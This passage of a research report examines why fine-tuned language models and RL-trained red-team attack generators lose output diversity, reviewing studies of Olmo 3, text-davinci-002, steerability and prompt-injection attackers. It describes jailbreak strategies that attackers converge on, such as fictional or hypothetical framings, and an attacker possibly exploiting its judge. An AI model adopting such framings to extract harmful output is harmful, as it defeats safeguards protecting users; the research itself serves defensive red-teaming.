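So fine-tuning does not always narrow a model. Supervised fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's outputs closer to that of its examples, and the surveys supplied up to 4.7 million answers from people who disagreed with one another. The examples used to fine-tune an assistant may be much more alike. InstructGPT's came from a single team of contractors, and if a set of examples lacks variety, a model that imitates it perfectly will lack variety as well.

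The guarantee doesn't apply to training on preferences. More comparisons can bring a policy closer to its optimal distribution, but Skobelev and colleagues point out that this distribution need not match the human one. If typicality bias has raised a ratio from 6:1 to 15:1 at the optimum, more comparisons from the same annotators will not correct it.

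## Which training stage narrows assistant models

The possible causes described in the last three sections would reduce diversity at different stages of training. If the cause is the reward objective or how a policy learns from it, diversity should fall mainly during reinforcement learning or DPO. Annotators' preference for typical text would also reduce it at those stages, because they are the first to use preferences. If the cause is narrow examples, diversity should already fall during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers can check by sampling from the same model after each stage.

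### The dispute over text-davinci-002

Much of the early discussion blamed RLHF, partly because of a mistake about one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, compared this instruction-following model with davinci, an older model that only continued text. When Janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. For a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42.

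Raising the sampling temperature did not restore variety. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and that at 1.9 the replies became nonsense before they had moved far from the usual answer. When Janus changed a sentence in the middle of a reply, the continuation usually returned to the same ending. But the narrowing depended on the prompt. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced more evenly distributed random numbers than davinci did.

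The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train this model. A comment on the update gives OpenAI's later description of the method, which was fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. That is a form of SFT, but RLHF may still have contributed, because RLHF models may have written some of those outputs.

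A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. The base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the two fine-tuned models across four random-number prompts. The reply also pointed out that RLHF normally includes a KL penalty and ordinary fine-tuning does not, so there was no obvious reason to expect RLHF to cause more mode collapse.

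Four prompts is a small sample, and commenters raised two good objections. One was that davinci is the wrong baseline, since both newer models came from a different base model, code-davinci-002. The reply's main comparison now uses that model. The other was that next-token entropy can miss the kind of sameness that readers notice. The commenter cited Paul Christiano's anecdote about a model that OpenAI had accidentally overtrained to produce positive text and that turned every story into a wedding party. Such stories could differ in almost every sentence, and so have high entropy, but all end the same way.

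In *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) trained models under controlled conditions and measured the variety of next-token predictions separately from the variety of whole outputs. They found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the two. Researchers who measure only one can therefore attribute the narrowing to a different stage from researchers who measure the other.

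*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), the best-known comparison of methods from this period, found that RLHF reduces diversity both among repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. In their review of this work, Karouzos and colleagues cite three studies that reached different conclusions. One attributes a loss of diversity in reasoning to SFT, another attributes a loss in storytelling to DPO, and the third, by O'Mahony and colleagues, attributes a loss in creative tasks to the reward step.

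### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Most companies release only the finished model. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, also released the versions in between, and Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions in all. One is the base model, and the other 12 descend from it by three routes:

- The Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then reinforcement learning followed.
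- The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models. They then went through DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO, and learned by reinforcement learning alone.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, removed any reasoning, and measured the average embedding distance between the answers. The tasks included summaries, maths, programming, stories and questions about contested values. The table shows how much each training stage changed that distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

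| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers among 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and for stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Wording became more varied over the same stages. EAD, a length-adjusted count of different word sequences, rose from an average of 0.42 across the 15 tasks to about 0.58 in both the Think and the Instruct models. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 probably makes the losses of diversity look slightly too small, because the base model's average distance is 0.32 at that temperature and 0.37 at its recommended one.

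Instruct training started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so the first number in the Instruct row is easy to misread. That Think model had 38% of its diversity left. The second round of SFT, on broader data, raised this to 62%, with gains on 13 of the 15 tasks. SFT therefore narrowed the model with one set of examples and widened it with another, which fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding, in their work on surveys and programs, that SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its examples. Some of the gain may come from retraining a narrow model on anything new.

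DPO then removed almost all the diversity that the second round of SFT had restored, an amount that varied widely by task. When predicting a short program's output, the Instruct models had 40% of the base model's diversity after the first round of SFT, 91% after the second and 28% after DPO. For stories, the figures were 44%, 51% and 42%, so most of the loss happened in the first round of SFT, before any preference training.

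DPO reduced the Instruct models' diversity by 23 points and the Think models' by only 4. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think models had little diversity left to lose, and that the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what these models already produced. This is plausible, but differences in the preference data could also explain some of the gap. The Instruct models' pairs included multi-turn conversations and judgements by GPT models.

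The Think and Instruct models ended up with similar levels of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the training data determines when a model loses diversity but not how much remains at the end, and that raising the final level would require changing the algorithm. Two training routes are weak evidence that final diversity is generally independent of the data, particularly since they share a base model, a first round of SFT, a pool of preference prompts and a reinforcement learning method.

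They also tested whether reasoning before the answer causes the narrowing, by making the Think models answer without it. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. The distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. However, the share of the model's summaries that a judge preferred to reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%, so some of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

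### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model that makes fewer mistakes scores as less diverse, but only a narrowing among its right answers counts as mode collapse.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks where a program can mark the answers. They measured the distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, a test of primary-school maths problems, the distance among all answers was 0.094 lower in the final Instruct model than in the base model, and the distance among correct answers was 0.061 lower. The ratio of these drops suggests that about 65% of the loss was narrowing among correct answers. The table gives the same ratio for all six tasks, calculated from the published averages, next to the shares that Karouzos and colleagues state.

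| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Narrowing among correct answers | Share stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format rules (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57% to 64% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python tasks (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
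| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57% to 64% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two columns of shares mostly match, but they differ on MBPP. The figures there, 62% and 38%, add up to 100%, so the paper may have swapped the two parts. Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of the structure of correct programs supports the higher figure, because it shows substantial narrowing on MBPP. The share of code fragments that two programs do not have in common fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

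The HumanEval row is the least certain. The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another, and the model solved so few problems that its correct answers come from a small and probably easy subset. The subset problem affects every task to a lesser degree, because only prompts with at least two correct answers count and the base model has fewer of those.

So on five of the six tasks, at least half of the lost diversity was among correct answers. The same calculation can't be done for stories, because no program can check whether a story is correct. A language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. The base model's 6.9 effective stories must therefore have included many weak ones, but how many is unknown.

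The narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, in which people sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, voting raises the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but adds only 0.4 points to the final Think model, which already scores 93%. In a fairer comparison, between two models that each solve about 49% of the algebra problems, voting adds 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model without reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the RL-Zero model's more varied correct answers. The variety of its errors probably matters more, because voting counts only final answers and so can remove mistakes that vary between attempts but not one that the model repeats every time.

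### How much reinforcement learning contributed

The 93% in the RL-Zero row does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause, because those models learned very little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, and a policy that has barely changed will keep its diversity.

After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model did change a great deal on one task, HumanEval, where it solved 66.5% of the problems. Its answers overall were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its correct answers were less varied (0.07 against 0.12). The base model's figure is shaky for the reasons above, so this is only a hint that reinforcement learning narrows correct answers once it starts to work.

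In the Instruct models, reinforcement learning cut the distance between GSM8K answers from 0.141 to 0.078, a drop equal to 37% of the base model's distance. Its average effect across all tasks was only 5%. Olmo 3's developers used no KL penalty at this stage, and a checker gave the rewards, so the objective rewards all correct answers equally and a loss this large would have to come from the learning process. The Think models went through the same kind of training but lost no diversity on GSM8K, probably because their answers were already nearly identical.

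None of this is strictly RLHF, because the rewards came from programs rather than a model of human preferences. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing a public set of models that includes versions trained by PPO. On a story-writing task, it measures the branching factor, which is roughly the effective number of plausible next tokens. SFT reduced the branching factor most. DPO and PPO reduced it further by similar amounts, while a version of DPO run in several rounds kept some of the breadth. The paper presents this as a case study rather than a ranking of algorithms, because training recipes vary so much between organisations. The wedding-party objection applies here too, because the branching factor is also based on next tokens.

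*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity by how predictable each new response becomes to a language model given the earlier ones, rather than by next-token entropy or embeddings. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, diversity fell after SFT, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. All three preregistered comparisons were statistically significant. In Olmo 3's Think models, diversity instead rose slightly after the reinforcement learning stage, so the effect of this stage seems to depend on the state of the model beforehand.

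These results favour training data as the explanation for the largest single loss of diversity, at least in models whose SFT examples come from a few other models. They provide less evidence about typicality bias, because DPO would narrow output whether annotators were biased or the objective amplified small differences in reward. In Olmo 3, the data, starting point and method all changed together. A cleaner experiment would train one base model on every combination of two SFT sets, one narrow and one broad, and two preference sets, repeating each combination with several random seeds.

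### Narrow defaults and the loss of steerability

A narrow default does less harm if users can override it. An assistant that suggests a meat recipe when it knows nothing about the user is still useful to a vegan if it changes its suggestion when told. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls this ability steerability and tests whether training damages it.

The study used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. It trained models to favour one side, then tested them on unseen questions. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions in both directions, for example by choosing the individualist answer when told to answer as an individualist and the collectivist answer when told to answer as a collectivist. The study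 applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

After three passes of SFT, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on almost every neutral question, and its steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. It also became much worse at identifying which answer matched which value, getting both sides right on 76% of questions before training and 11% after. Multiple choice exaggerates the damage, though. When the same models answered in their own words and were told to argue for the untrained side, a judge still rated them 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance, compared with 6.28 for the original model.

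Dierking and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their RLHF runs, which directly tests the optimal-distribution formula. Their β is the inverse of the one in this report, so the values here are converted. At β = 0.2, the model chose the trained side on 52% of neutral questions, close to the 50% average before training. This rose to 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02. The reward models typically scored the trained side 0.1 to 0.5 higher. A difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 4.5 at β = 0.2 and by more than three million at β = 0.02, so the formula predicts a sharp change somewhere in this range.

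Disagreement among annotators did little to prevent narrowing. Dierking and colleagues simulated it by reversing the preferred answer on some training questions. With a quarter of them reversed, the model still chose the majority's side 93% of the time at β = 0.001, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45% reversed, it did so 70% of the time. Xiao and colleagues' theory of preference collapse would lead us to expect this, since it implies that a model trained on a three-to-one majority will choose the majority's side almost every time.

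In free-text answers, the default moved further towards the trained side as the KL penalty β fell, but the loss of steerability depended on the length of training. After 48 updates, every RLHF model scored between 5.96 and 6.17 for following instructions, close to the original model's 6.28. By the end of training, they had all fallen to between 4.3 and 5.5, and the models with stronger KL penalties tended to score lowest.

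The way the researchers calculated the penalty may explain why a stronger one seemed to make the model harder to steer. They computed both the reward and the penalty over the two answer options only. The penalty therefore did nothing to keep the rest of the model's text close to the reference model's, and longer training gave that text more time to drift. At β = 0.1, the final models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, compared with more than 90% for the original model, and the judge rejected almost a third of their free-text answers as malformed. A penalty on the whole text, as in ordinary RLHF, might have protected steerability better.

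The size of β did matter in multiple choice, where steerability fell faster at smaller values in both RLHF and DPO. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini remained steerable on more than 80% of questions at β = 2 and on fewer than 25% at β = 0.05, although its default had moved almost completely to the trained side in both cases. So a model can have a one-sided default and still follow instructions to take the other side. Each setting had only one training run, and real assistants learn from many signals instead of a single one-sided one, so the exact thresholds should not be applied to them.

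The lost ability was also easy to restore. Dierking and colleagues trained the Llama models that had become almost impossible to steer only to identify which answer matched which value. Steerability rose to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side on 90% of neutral questions. The similar wording of the prompts for identifying and choosing an answer may have helped. But brief training on the same questions could hardly have taught both sets of values from scratch, so most of what the models needed was probably still in their weights.

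## What narrows a red-team attack generator

An attacker's reward usually comes from a classifier rather than from people comparing texts, so people's preference for familiar wording is less likely to cause narrowing in attackers than in assistants. Still, attackers narrowed in the first experiments. Perez and colleagues built both their attacker and their target chatbot from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had already drawn offensive replies, then trained it by reinforcement learning with KL penalties of three strengths. In the table, Self-BLEU ranges from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

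| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42 | 71% |
| After fine-tuning on successes | 8.7% | 50 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 52 | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79 | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84 | 23% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 49 | 69% |

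With the strongest penalty, the attacker was about as varied and as successful as the human testers. Most of the narrowing happened as the penalty's weight, α, fell from 0.4 to 0.35. Perez and colleagues multiplied the penalty by α and the reward term by 1 − α, so the ratio of the two weights, which plays the role of β, fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Reducing this ratio by a fifth doubled the success rate and nearly halved the share of unique sequences. At a weight of 0.3, most of the questions contained the word "invisible".

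The reward was the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability that the reply was inoffensive, which may help explain why the change was so sharp. A reply that the classifier rated 90% likely to be offensive earned 2.3, and one rated 99% likely earned 4.6. Two successful questions could therefore earn very different rewards, and the optimal distribution magnifies such differences exponentially.

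Other early attackers had the same problem. *DiveR-CT* (2024) says they often lost diversity and became deterministic despite a KL penalty, and *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports a collapse onto very similar prompts when the reward had no diversity term.

### Why controlling tokens is not enough

*PISmith* (2026) explains why a KL penalty is a poor safeguard for an attacker by splitting it into two parts:

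KL(policy, reference) = −H(policy) + H(policy, reference).

H(policy) is the policy's entropy, so the penalty favours variety. H(policy, reference) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the policy's prompts. It grows when the attacker writes prompts that the reference model rarely writes.

Suppose an attacker always uses one kind of prompt, to which the reference model gives a probability of 10%. Its KL divergence from the reference model is ln 10, or 2.3. If it instead spreads its prompts evenly over ten unusual kinds, each with a reference probability of 0.01%, the KL is 9.2 − 2.3 = 6.9. The KL penalty is therefore smaller for the attacker that repeats itself. This matters more for attackers than for assistants, because an attacker has to move far from ordinary requests to find prompts that work.

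*PISmith* replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, but a bonus on token entropy doesn't guarantee varied strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a similar bonus on a 14-billion-parameter attacker. They applied it only to the first five tokens of each prompt, which set the attack's approach, and increased it when rewards were low. A maximum weight of 0.1 kept entropy from collapsing, but at 0.15 entropy rose sharply and the prompts became incoherent.

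They also tried a method that estimates how each token's update will change entropy and rescales the updates to keep the total change close to zero. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1 and compared eight attacks for each test behaviour.

| Method | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy control | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
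| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rescaled updates | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased diversity slightly but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the gain in diversity was mostly superficial. Without the bonus, the attacker nearly always presented its request as part of a work of fiction. The bonus made the fictional or professional setting vary more, but the underlying approach stayed the same. They attribute the narrowing to the reward, which favours whichever framing works reliably and gives no incentive to try others. Their comparison doesn't include an untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much training reduced diversity.

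In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They ran two attackers trained with GRPO, *PISmith* and RL-Hammer, against two fixed agents. A language model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies each attacker had found so far explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against one agent and 0.35 against the other, while *PISmith*'s stagnated or declined after the first two of nine intervals.

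A higher success rate did not guarantee better training data. Against a small Qwen model, *PISmith* succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. He et al. then used each attacker's successful attacks to train the agent by reinforcement learning. In the comparison with the largest gap, new attacks succeeded against the agent trained on *PISmith*'s attacks on 19 of 40 test tasks, and against the agent trained on RL-Hammer's on 11. The other three comparisons, with another model or another training method, differed by only one or two tasks.

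### Three runs with success as the only reward

Tava aimed to measure the loss of diversity from the start of training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviours. A prompt earned a reward of 1 if a judge classified the defender's answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. After every two attacker updates, the defender was trained with DPO to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had given.

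Tava repeated this for 24 attacker updates in three runs with different random seeds. The table shows ADR, the attacker's embedding spread as a fraction of the untrained attacker's, and the share of 26 test behaviours for which the first attack succeeded against the original defender.

| Run | ADR after 8 updates | After 16 | After 24 | First-try success, untrained | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
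| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

First-try success rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the attacks lost well over a third of their spread. The share of near-duplicates among attacks for the same behaviour rose from at most 5% to between 13% and 21%. Most attacks were still not near-duplicates, so the range of attacks narrowed substantially but did not collapse onto a single prompt.

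ADR rose above 1 early in both runs. In the first, it reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two. Measured after eight updates, the first run's attacker would have seemed slightly more varied than before training, even though its first-try success had already risen from 4% to 42%. This may be because nearly all of the untrained attacker's prompts fail, so training first moves probability from common failures to rarer successes. That can widen the distribution before one kind of success becomes dominant.

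The kinds of attack that worked also changed. An automatic classifier sorted successful attacks into seven broad families. Requests to put the material into another format fell from 65% of the untrained attackers' successes to 16% of those in the last three updates, while hypothetical framings rose from none to 63%. The starting figures are rough because the untrained attackers had only 20 successes in total. At the end, hypothetical framings made up 79% of successes in the first run but 32% in the third, although both runs had an ADR of 0.63.

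Tava stopped after 24 updates, partly for budget reasons and partly because the confidence intervals for all three runs had fallen below 0.75, the threshold set in advance for a loss of diversity. Stopping at that point makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. It is unlikely to have caused the decline, since ADR had been falling unevenly for many updates in all three runs. The runs had no comparison group, so they show that narrowing happened but not why.

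### Frozen and retrained defenders

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the follow-up, examines six possible causes:

- The defender learns to resist some attacks, which leaves fewer that work.
- Some kinds of attack succeed more often from the start.
- Training reinforces successful attacks and so produces more of the same.
- The random selection of examples for each update favours some attacks.
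- A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region.
- The measure falls for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as longer prompts.

Tava ran the training three times with one seed: once with a retrained defender as before, once with a frozen defender, and once with a retrained defender and the attacker's learning rate halved. The success rates in the table are calculated over all attacks on the test behaviours, again against the original defender.

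| Measurement | Frozen defender | Retrained defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Attack success rate after 12 updates | 61% | 50% | 16% |
| Attack success rate after 24 updates | 67% | 84% | 53% |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 10 | 16 | 19 |

The attacker with the frozen defender narrowed soonest, and after 24 updates it was about as narrow as the one with the retrained defender. If the defender's learning had caused the narrowing, freezing the defender should have prevented or reduced it.

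Tava concludes that retraining the defender delays narrowing by about six updates, but the real delay may be shorter. In the earlier study's three runs, which also retrained the defender, ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, close to the frozen defender's 10. Some delay is still plausible, because after 12 updates all four runs with a retrained defender had a higher ADR (0.70 to 0.89) than the run with a frozen defender (0.50). But chance differences are large early in training, and the frozen and retrained runs already differed in ADR by 0.16 after two updates, before any defender had changed.

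Each defender update was also only about 12 optimiser steps, so heavier retraining might do more. *Active Attacks* relies on periodically retraining the target model to push the attacker towards new weaknesses.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern at a much larger scale in *GPT-Red*. They trained OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red, whose attacks helped train GPT-5.6. In their experiments, attackers trained without a learning defender were more likely to collapse, but attackers trained against a single learning defender often collapsed too. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. They report no diversity measurements, so their account supports Tava's result but doesn't show how large the effect is.

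Halving the learning rate mostly slowed training. After 12 updates, that attacker had kept nearly all of its diversity, but only 16% of its attacks succeeded. Tava also compared the three attackers at checkpoints where 40% to 50% of their attacks succeeded. The average ADR was 0.93 with the retrained defender, 0.75 at half the learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen defender. Each average covers at most four checkpoints, but they provide no evidence that a lower learning rate preserves diversity when attackers are equally successful.

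### How success leads to repetition

According to *SEMA-Auto* (2026), Hong and colleagues attribute the narrowing to reinforcement learning, which finds a few effective prompts and then reinforces them until the policy is deterministic. Tava's records from the training runs let us check parts of this account.

In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than all valid attacks on the same behaviours in all 72 updates. Over the first three updates, the average distance between successes was 73%, 77% and 87% of the average distance between all valid attacks. The reward therefore favoured a narrower set of attacks from the start. The 72 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 72 separate experiments, because they come from three attackers that each changed gradually.

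New attacks that resembled earlier successes were also more likely to succeed. Tava matched each attack to the most similar attack on the same behaviour from the previous update. Over updates 2 to 12 in all three new runs, attacks succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often when their match had succeeded than when it had failed. This advantage was about the same whether or not the defender had just changed, so the defender's small updates evidently did little to block the approaches that had just worked.

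The attacks were most clearly repetitive in their opening words. In the last four updates, 83% to 88% of the training attacks against the retrained defender started with the same four words. The share was 80% to 92% with the frozen defender and 62% to 77% at half the learning rate. From the seventh update on, attacks with the common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than others. Some of that lead may come from practice, since an attacker could get better at the kind of attack it makes most often.

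Even a modest lead like this can make GRPO steadily favour the common opening. Against the retrained defender, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time late in training, and the others succeeded 52% of the time. Suppose that 14 of the 16 attacks for one behaviour use the opening. The group's expected mean reward is then 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Attacks with the opening have an average advantage of about +0.03, and the others have about −0.18. Training therefore makes the alternatives less likely even though more than half of them work.

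Tava's measurements show this pattern. At updates 9 to 14, when the opening was spreading, attacks that used it had average advantages of 0.07 to 0.28. From update 17, theirs was near zero, while that of the other attacks was between −0.12 and −0.18 for several updates.

Tava did not measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. The indirect evidence is mixed. If reinforcement drives the change, families that are common among successes should be more common in the next batch. The correlation was 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the three new runs, but only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the earlier ones. Families may be too broad to show the effect. In one earlier run, the mix of families became more even while the average distance between attacks of the same family fell from 0.21 to 0.13.

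### Minor causes and problems of measurement

Random selection of training examples contributed almost nothing to the narrowing. Each update trained on at most 512 of the roughly 1,200 to 1,500 attacks with a non-zero advantage, and the variety of the selected attacks was within 2% of that of the full set.

A few updates were extremely large. In the run with the frozen defender, the average KL divergence from the original model reached 2,562 at the second update, while most updates kept it below 3. The run with the largest spikes also narrowed first, so the spikes may have made it narrow sooner. But they can't be the main cause of the narrowing, because the attacker with half the learning rate had no comparable spikes and still lost 29% of its spread.

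Part of the measured decline in ADR comes from attacks getting longer. The untrained attacker's prompts averaged 221 characters. After 24 updates, they averaged 418 with the frozen defender, 311 with the retrained one and 367 at half the learning rate. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final ADR from 0.52 to 0.57 with the frozen defender, from 0.55 to 0.68 with the retrained one and from 0.71 to 0.84 at half the learning rate. By that estimate, length accounts for about a tenth, three tenths and nearly half of the declines, respectively.

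Those shares are very uncertain. When Tava drew a new set of attacks from the same retrained-defender run, the adjustment raised ADR by 0.02 instead of 0.13. In the earlier study, it removed about a fifth of the decline.

A measure based on word sequences showed almost no decline. It calculates the share of distinct three-word sequences in two attacks that appear in only one of them. Its average was 0.95 at the first update and never fell more than 2% below that. Attacks on the same behaviour share so few exact sequences that the measure starts close to its maximum.

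The distance also barely falls when attacks share an opening. A 50-word attack contains 48 three-word sequences, and two such attacks that share only their first four words have two of those sequences in common. Together they contain 94 different sequences, so the distance is 1 − 2/94, or 0.98. The attacker could begin every prompt with the same four words and still get a nearly perfect score.

Embedding distances show the repetition much more clearly. With the retrained defender, the average distance fell from 0.211 to 0.109 between attacks on the same behaviour, and from 0.232 to 0.136 between attacks on different behaviours. The trained attacker's prompts for different behaviours were therefore closer together, on average, than the untrained attacker's prompts for the same behaviour.

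### The objective or the learning process

These results suggest that the reward drives the narrowing. Some attacks succeed more often than others, and training on success alone makes those attacks more common. The narrowing occurred even though the attacker's training used no human comparisons or example attacks, and it continued when the defender stayed fixed. It is less clear whether the narrow output is optimal under the objective or results from how the attacker learns.

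Every successful attack received a reward of exactly 1. If the attacker could tell in advance which prompts would work, the optimal distribution would be close to the untrained attacker's with the failures removed. In Tava's frozen-defender run, the distance between successful attacks was 79% to 92% of the distance between all attacks over the first 12 updates, and the untrained attacker generated the first batch. Removing the untrained attacker's failures would therefore reduce its spread by at most about a fifth, whereas training reduced it by nearly half. This estimate is rough because it covers only behaviours with at least two successes, and there were few of those at first.

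On this reading, the attacker became narrower than its objective required, which suggests that the learning process caused the narrowing. But a real attacker cannot predict exactly which prompts will work. It can learn that one general approach works more often than another, and the approach that works more often earns more reward on average.

Suppose that an untrained attacker uses two approaches equally often, and they succeed 60% and 50% of the time. With Tava's KL weight of 0.005, the standard formula multiplies the odds of using the better approach by e^20, or nearly 500 million. GRPO's way of estimating the penalty may act more like a forward KL, in which case the attacker would still use the better approach about 98% of the time. An objective this sensitive could explain the observed narrowing even if the learning process contributed nothing. It is hard to tell whether the objective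 or the learning process was responsible, because nobody knows how much the approaches' success rates differed before training.

The judge is another source of doubt, because the same classifier supplied the rewards and measured success, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. If it tends to misclassify the defender's answers to one kind of prompt as harmful, the attacker may have converged on a weakness in the judge rather than the defender. Relying on a single encoder is less of a problem, because the spread of the common opening is evidence of narrowing that doesn't depend on embeddings.

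The evidence about what causes narrowing is also more tentative than the evidence that it occurs. Each condition in the follow-up had only one run, and Tava specified only two measurements in advance: ADR after 12 updates and its rate of change from update 3 to update 12. All results after update 12, and all comparisons of successes, neighbours and openings, are exploratory.

Most importantly, none of the runs changed the reward. Tava suggests adding a reward term for differences between attacks, or adjusting the advantages within each group. If ADR then stayed higher at the same success rate, that would be direct evidence that rewarding success alone narrows the attacker. Measuring the probability of a fixed set of attacks before and after each update would test the other missing step, whether a high advantage makes an attack more frequent.

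## Rewards and constraints on the embeddings of generated prompts

Rewards for differences between attacks, which Tava suggested as a next step, date back to 2023. In most designs, the attacker gets a higher reward when a prompt's embedding is far from those of other prompts. The designs differ in which model makes the embeddings, which prompts they compare a new one with, and whether they reward distance, penalize closeness, or maximize distance under constraints.

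### Distance within a batch

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues added the cosine distances between the prompts in a training batch to the attacker's reward. They describe the term in words. For a batch of n prompts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, it amounts to something like

reward(xᵢ) = R(xᵢ) + λ · (1/(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all j ≠ i,

where R is the classifier's score for the target model's response. The embeddings came from the target model itself. When the target was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, whose internal activations outsiders could not read, a separate text encoder supplied them.

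The first experiment looked for prompts that made GPT-2-xl produce toxic text. Less than 1% of its text was toxic without an attack, compared with 31% in response to the trained attackers' prompts. When the researchers removed the distance term, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the responses was toxic. The second experiment looked for prompts that made text-davinci-002 produce obviously false statements. The share of statements classified as false, by the same classifiers that supplied the reward, rose from 30% to 74%. Without the distance term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

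The 0% is surprising, because Perez and colleagues' attackers became more successful as their prompts became less varied. This attacker may have stopped exploring before it found anything that worked, or it may have found text that fooled only the classifier it trained against, since a different classifier measured the 0% and the 31%. The distance term helped the attacker succeed as well as making its prompts more varied.

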